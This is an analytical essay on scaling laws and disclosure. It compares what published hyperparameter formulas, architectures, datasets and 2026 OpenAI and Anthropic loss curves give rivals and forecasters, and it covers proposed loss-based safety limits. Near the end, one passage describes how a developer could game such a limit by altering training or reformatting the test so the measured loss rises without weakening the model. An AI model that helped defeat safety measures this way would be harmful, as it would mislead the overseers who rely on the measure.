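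To test the law, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model called Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both on the same 1 trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much compute. The models' final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on the benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, though the dense model did much better on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

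This supports the law well, but the exact multiplier is less certain. In Epoch AI's refit, a difference of 0.01 in loss at this scale corresponds to roughly a fifth of the compute, so the true multiplier could be from about 6 to 9. The test also covered only one design at one size.

Earlier scaling laws supported different design choices. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixtures of experts shrinks beyond a certain scale, which might have persuaded a rival to keep building dense models. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to training every model on the same amount of text, although mixtures of experts need more. Another group found that smaller experts always helped, but it used the same hyperparameters in all experiments and did not test experts as small as those Tian and colleagues tested. Ant knew of DeepSeek's formulas for learning rate and batch size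 but fitted its own before comparing architectures. It found that mixtures of experts need larger batches than dense models because each expert learns from only part of every batch.

### Better models and fewer experiments

If all 300 models had used 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the largest budget in Ant's main experiments, the sweep would have cost about $200,000. A rival could save at most that much on trial runs, but if it switched from dense models because of the law, it could cut the cost of its main run to about a seventh. The contrast is greater for the transformer. By Barnett's count, its developers' experiments would cost about $90 today, but the design may have improved efficiency by a factor of hundreds.

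StepFun trained about 3,700 models to find Step Law, but in its own test, using the law instead of DeepSeek's formulas helped only as much as training on about 30% more text. A published formula can therefore save rivals many more trial runs than a data pipeline such as FineWeb's, which took about 70, even if the pipeline improves the final model more.

Magic's largest training attempts in late 2024 kept failing until it fixed its software, numerical precision and rules for scaling hyperparameters. It then made tens of changes to its architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, testing each on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute. By September 2026, Magic could match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. Better hyperparameter rules helped make large runs work, but Magic credits the efficiency gain to the combined changes, most of which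 it has not described. It also found that many improvements in tiny models disappeared in large ones, so a rival would still need to test each change at several scales.

The table compares the three kinds of disclosure. The costs are for published work and exclude most failed experiments.

| Disclosure | Cost to find independently | Portability | Can rivals learn it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling or hyperparameter formula | $150,000 to $2 million | High for the form, low for the constants | Not from weights, though many reports list the final settings |
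| Architecture | $90 to $350,000 | Usually high after retuning | Yes, if the weights are public |
| Description of data | $6,000 to $2.4 million | High for methods, low for an exact copy | Only in part, since weights don't reveal the text |

For a newcomer, a released dataset is probably worth the most, followed by a proven architecture and then a formula. If better data tripled efficiency, a $10 million run would match a $30 million one, a saving of $20 million. The formula in the first section's example was worth $0.6 million. A description of the data helps much less than the dataset itself, because the newcomer still has to collect and process the text. A newcomer that copies an open model's architecture can often copy its listed learning rate and batch size too, which further reduces the value of a formula. Since good datasets and architectures are already public, a new disclosure adds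 only its improvement over the best of them.

A frontier rival already has a large dataset and a working pipeline, so it would gain less from another laboratory's corpus. A new filtering method could still help, but a portable architecture idea is probably the most valuable disclosure, particularly from a competitor that keeps its weights closed. In the first section's example, the rival plans a $500 million run and would spend $25 million on its own sweep. An idea that made the run 5% more efficient would be worth as much as the sweep. A fitted formula can be worth that much only if it corrects a mistake the rival is also making, as Chinchilla did.

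## What forecasters gain from fits and loss curves

Forecasters read a scaling paper for the relation between compute and loss. They have little use for most of what a rival would copy from it, because they have no training run to configure. They can estimate the compute a laboratory will have in two years and use the relation to predict the loss its models should reach. They can also work backward from an announced loss to a rough estimate of how much compute the laboratory used, or how much its methods improved.

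### Converting compute into loss

The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for model size and data. If a developer always splits its compute optimally, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so the model-size term A/N^α falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term falls at the same rate, and the formula simplifies to

L = E + k · C^(−g), where g = αβ/(α+β)

In the formula L = E + kC^−g, L is the loss, C is training compute in FLOP, and E is the irreducible loss. More compute can reduce only the part above E. With the constants from Epoch AI's refit, g is (0.3478 × 0.3658)/0.7136, or 0.178, and k is about 2,708. Training runs of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP should reach losses of 1.960, 1.912 and 1.880. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by less than 3%, because most of the total is irreducible.

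Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/g) times as much compute. The table gives this and other figures for DeepMind's published coefficients and for the refit.

| Reduction in reducible loss | Compute needed, published coefficients | Compute needed, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 50% | 91 times | 49 times |
| 75% | 8,300 times | 2,400 times |

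A forecaster who relied on the published formula in 2022 would have expected each halving to take nearly twice as much additional compute as the refit suggests.

A laboratory can also lower its loss by improving its algorithms or data. Forecasters therefore convert a fall in loss into effective compute, the amount of compute that would have produced the same fall with the old methods. A laboratory that uses five times as much compute and adopts methods with a compute multiplier of 2 has ten times as much effective compute. The loss alone doesn't show how much of that increase came from compute and how much from better methods.

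### The GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that this kind of forecast could work for a flagship model. OpenAI fitted a power law plus an irreducible loss to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without using any of that run's results, and the prediction was very close.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, and kept using this test for later models. In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a member of the GPT-4.5 team called the internal codebase "a very good held out", because the team knew that it had never leaked onto the web. A model that has seen the test text can score well from memory, so forecasters can trust a loss on private code more than one on public web pages.

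The GPT-4 report withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. It gave the form of the curve but not the fitted constants, and its chart showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Forecasters learned that loss could be predicted across four orders of magnitude of compute, but not how many FLOP any point on the chart represented. The report also showed rivals that a program of careful small runs was worth building, though they still had to build their own.

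### The loss curves of late 2026

OpenAI disclosed much more on November 22, 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%.

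Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Under the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Such limits need a public measure of progress, so the safety argument applied to publishing the losses, not the methods that produced them.

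Anthropic followed on December 4 with its own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than the others and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

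Both companies plotted loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would still like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. Anthropic has come closest to providing this by saying that most of its 2026 models each took less than 10^26 FLOP. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said many took far less, 机器之心 reports. This gives forecasters an upper limit for most of the models but no individual values. It also suggests that much of Anthropic's recent progress came from better methods rather than enormous training runs.

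### What a fall in loss implies

Without the compute axis, a forecaster can still try to work backwards from the losses. If the exponent g and the irreducible loss E stay the same, a fall from L₁ to L₂ takes an increase in effective compute of

((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/g)

OpenAI has published neither g nor E for its codebase, so the table below is only illustrative. It uses the Chinchilla exponents, which DeepMind measured on different text, and applies them to the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76.

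| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute, refit's exponent | Effective compute, published exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.50 | 13 times | 19 times |
| 0.60 | 41 times | 74 times |
| 0.65 | 125 times | 271 times |

If the irreducible loss is 0.5, the refit's exponent gives (0.41/0.26)^(1/0.178), or about 13. Assuming 0.6 instead roughly triples the result, because the irreducible loss determines what share of the reducible loss each fall removes. The same uncertainty affects predictions. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where OpenAI expects new capabilities, would take about 6 times more effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.5 and about 25 times more if it is 0.6.

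GPT-4.5 provides a rough check on the borrowed exponent. The team said that OpenAI treated each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase, so half a number would be about tenfold. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). With the refit's exponent and an irreducible loss of 0.5 or 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.876 implies only a 1.6- to 1.9-fold increase.

If GPT-4.5 really had a tenfold gain in effective compute, loss on OpenAI's code falls much more slowly with compute than the refit suggests. At that rate, cutting loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 180,000 times more effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.5, and about 490,000 times more if it is 0.6, which is hard to believe. Either GPT-4.5's gain was much less than tenfold, or later models changed something that a fixed curve can't describe, such as the amount of code in their training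 data. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a fitted exponent and the compute for each model.

The tokenizer adds another uncertainty. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change to a larger-vocabulary tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. Without a correction, this rise would hide some of the progress after GPT-4. Reporting loss per byte of text, as DeepSeek did in 2024, avoids the problem.

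### The acceleration in 2026

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the result depends on how one draws the lines, since there are only 13 models in all, and METR puts the speedup at about four to ten times.

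OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months at the newer pace, but would take more than three years at the older one.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, as Cotra and Denain point out, because each equal fall in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Suppose again that the irreducible loss is 0.5 and the refit's exponent applies. A fall of 0.156 from GPT-4's level takes about 15 times more effective compute, and a second fall of the same size takes about 210 times more than that. A laboratory that increased its effective compute by the same factor every year would therefore see its loss fall by less each year.

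Something must therefore have changed in early 2026, and forecasts depend on what it was. OpenAI may have started to use much more compute for pretraining, which it can continue only as long as its budget grows. It may have found better algorithms, perhaps with help from AI, in which case the faster pace could last. It may also have trained on more code, which would lower the loss on its codebase without improving the models as much elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies AI progress, suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

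A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind its own potential and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, criticized METR for leaving this out and argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra also left enough time for another large training run, which outside estimates usually put at three to four months. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research and then used computing power it had already built up. gw called this the null hypothesis to beat, but did not claim it was definitely true.

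The illustrative conversion gives this view some support. If the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took 13 to 41 times more effective compute, then effective compute grew about two- to threefold a year over the three and a half years since GPT-4. That rate is not unusual, given that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute alone was on course to grow 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. The flat stretch before 2026 would then be the anomaly, since a fall of 0.022 a year from GPT-4's level corresponds to growth of only 1.4- or 1.5-fold a year. But if the much slower rate implied by GPT-4.5 is right, ordinary catching up cannot account for the later drop.

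Anthropic's curve also fits gw's explanation better than it fits an industry-wide speedup. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, which would have left Anthropic with less to catch up on.

Capability trends also differ between companies. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's trend on this index became about twice as steep in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's trend steepened similarly only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later speedup also came from large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than from coding agents helping with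 AI research. If so, a forecaster who attributed each speedup to a new cause would count one advance twice.

Neither of these breaks matches the one in OpenAI's loss. The ECI and METR's capability index show no change of trend in early 2026. On December 5, three METR researchers offered a possible reason, which Techkoll summarizes. Models also differ in how effectively they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning, and improving at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mostly in this way and its later ones mostly through pretraining, capabilities could rise steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, which had less review than its reports.

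Cotra and Denain also discuss what other data would help. Training compute for each model would show how much of the break came from larger runs. Losses on several kinds of text would show whether OpenAI's models had mainly become better at code. The most useful evidence on whether algorithms had improved would be a comparison of old and new methods at the same training compute.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

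A forecaster who predicts loss correctly still has to predict what a model with that loss can do. The base model's loss doesn't reflect any gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan used OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's internal capability index to show how large this gap can be. The figures below come from oaoage's account.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
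| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) points out. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

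OpenAI's loss curve has the same weakness over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who forecast from loss alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Forecasters can learn such links afterwards, for example that one model began to make important mathematical discoveries at a loss of about 0.76, but a single case is a poor guide to what will happen at 0.69.

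Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured how much open-weight models improved in ways not reflected in their loss. The study used 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted to be comparable across tokenizers. The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores.

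Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). A forecaster who assumed that capability at a given loss stays constant would have missed about half of the annual improvement.

The study also addresses one objection to OpenAI's test. Ord had argued that loss on code exaggerates recent progress because developers now train more heavily on code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that the choice of data made little difference. This weakens the objection, but only indirectly, because none of the models came from OpenAI. Ivanov is also unsure whether the 52% figure would hold for closed models, particularly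 if a limit on loss pushed companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own private code, so forecasters can compare the slopes of their curves but not the losses themselves. If an OpenAI model has a loss of 0.76 and a Claude model has a loss of 0.80, forecasters can't tell from those figures which is better. Sharing a test set would solve this, but the text would be less private and could end up in someone's training data.

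Published losses could also become less informative if companies used them to set limits. Kaplan warned that a developer could change its training or reformat the test to raise the measured loss without weakening the model. Ivanov describes an extreme case in which a developer trains a model never to use the letter Z. Any test text containing a Z would then give an infinite loss, however good the model was at everything else.

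### Gains that vary with scale

Long-range forecasters also need to know whether new methods help more as training runs grow. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has asked for data on how algorithmic gains vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' study of transformers and LSTMs is among the few public attempts to measure this, but most of its models were tiny compared with commercial ones.

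Suppose an old method has the refit's exponent of 0.178, a new one has an exponent of 0.20, and both reach the same loss at 10^22 FLOP. The new method's compute multiplier is then 1.8 at 10^24 FLOP and 3.1 at 10^26. A forecaster who saw only the result at 10^22 would conclude that the new method was no better than the old one, while one who saw only the result at 10^26 and assumed a constant multiplier would overestimate how much the new method helped smaller developers.

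Predictions about AI systems that do AI research also depend on whether good ideas already work in small experiments. If they do, such systems could test many ideas with little compute each. If the best ideas show their value only in large runs, the supply of chips would limit how quickly research could speed up.

A laboratory could answer Davidson's request without describing any of its inventions. It could take its complete training recipes from 2024 and 2026, train models of several sizes with each, and publish the compute multiplier at each scale. Forecasters would get the trend, and rivals would learn how much the laboratory's training had improved but not which changes were responsible.

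### What each disclosure would give a rival

The items forecasters want differ in how useful they are to rivals. The table sorts them by what each would give the two kinds of rival if the developer published nothing else.

| Item | Use to forecasters | Use to a newcomer | Use to a frontier rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss by date | Shows the pace of pretraining progress | Almost none | Shows where a competitor stands and that pretraining still pays |
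| Compute for each model | Separates larger runs from better methods | Helps in planning a budget | Reveals a competitor's efficiency and the scale of its runs |
| Exponent for loss against compute | Predicts the return on more compute | Little | A benchmark for its own recipe |
| Separate exponents for model size and data | Predict model sizes and demand for data | An allocation rule, if the data and architecture are similar | A check on its own rule |
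| Irreducible loss | Needed to convert losses into compute | Almost none | Almost none |
| Hyperparameter coefficients | Little, apart from limits on batch size | Usable settings, if they carry over | Little, because its design differs |

Loss by date is the only item that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published in full. It contains no instructions, so a newcomer planning a single run gets no settings from it. Like OpenAI's o1 chart, though, it can show a frontier rival that an approach is still improving. After seeing OpenAI's curve, a competitor that had shifted most of its effort to reinforcement learning might decide to spend more on pretraining. Both curves end with at least one unreleased model, so rivals also learn something about those models.

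The compute axis is more sensitive. A company that knew how much compute OpenAI had used to go from 0.91 to 0.76 could compare that with its own progress and see whether it was falling behind in efficiency, though it still wouldn't know how to catch up. Plotting compute as a fraction of the flagship model's, as the GPT-4 report does, would keep the absolute size of the runs secret and still serve most forecasts. OpenAI could set GPT-4's compute to 1 and give every later model's as a multiple of it.

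Knowing the compute used to train every model would not replace a fitted exponent. OpenAI's 13 models used different data, architectures and tokenizers, so a curve drawn through them would mix the effect of scale with the effect of better methods. Forecasters need at least one curve and its constants, fitted to models trained with the same recipe, like the curve in the GPT-4 report.

A developer can publish the combined exponent g without publishing α and β. Forecasters can predict loss from g alone, but an allocation rule requires α and β separately, and many different pairs give the same g. The refit's values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a g of 0.178 and imply that model size should grow as compute to the power 0.51. Values of α = 0.25 and β = 0.62 give the same g but imply a power of 0.71. A rival that knew only g could not tell which rule was right. Over a thousandfold increase in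 compute, the two rules differ by a factor of about four in model size.

Publishing the irreducible loss has the best ratio of benefit to risk. Without it, two equally plausible assumptions give estimates of 13 and 41 times for OpenAI's recent progress. The number is specific to a particular test text and tokenizer, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure a model on OpenAI's private code, so a rival could use it only to make the same forecasts.

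Hyperparameter coefficients help rivals far more than they help forecasters. A formula such as DeepSeek's gives a newcomer a learning rate it can use the same day, but a forecaster can't calculate future losses from it. Forecasters have used batch-size rules to estimate when data movement will limit training runs, but they need only the batch-size exponent for this, not the learning-rate formula or the details of the sweep. A developer could withhold nearly all of its hyperparameter research and still give forecasters almost everything they can use from it.
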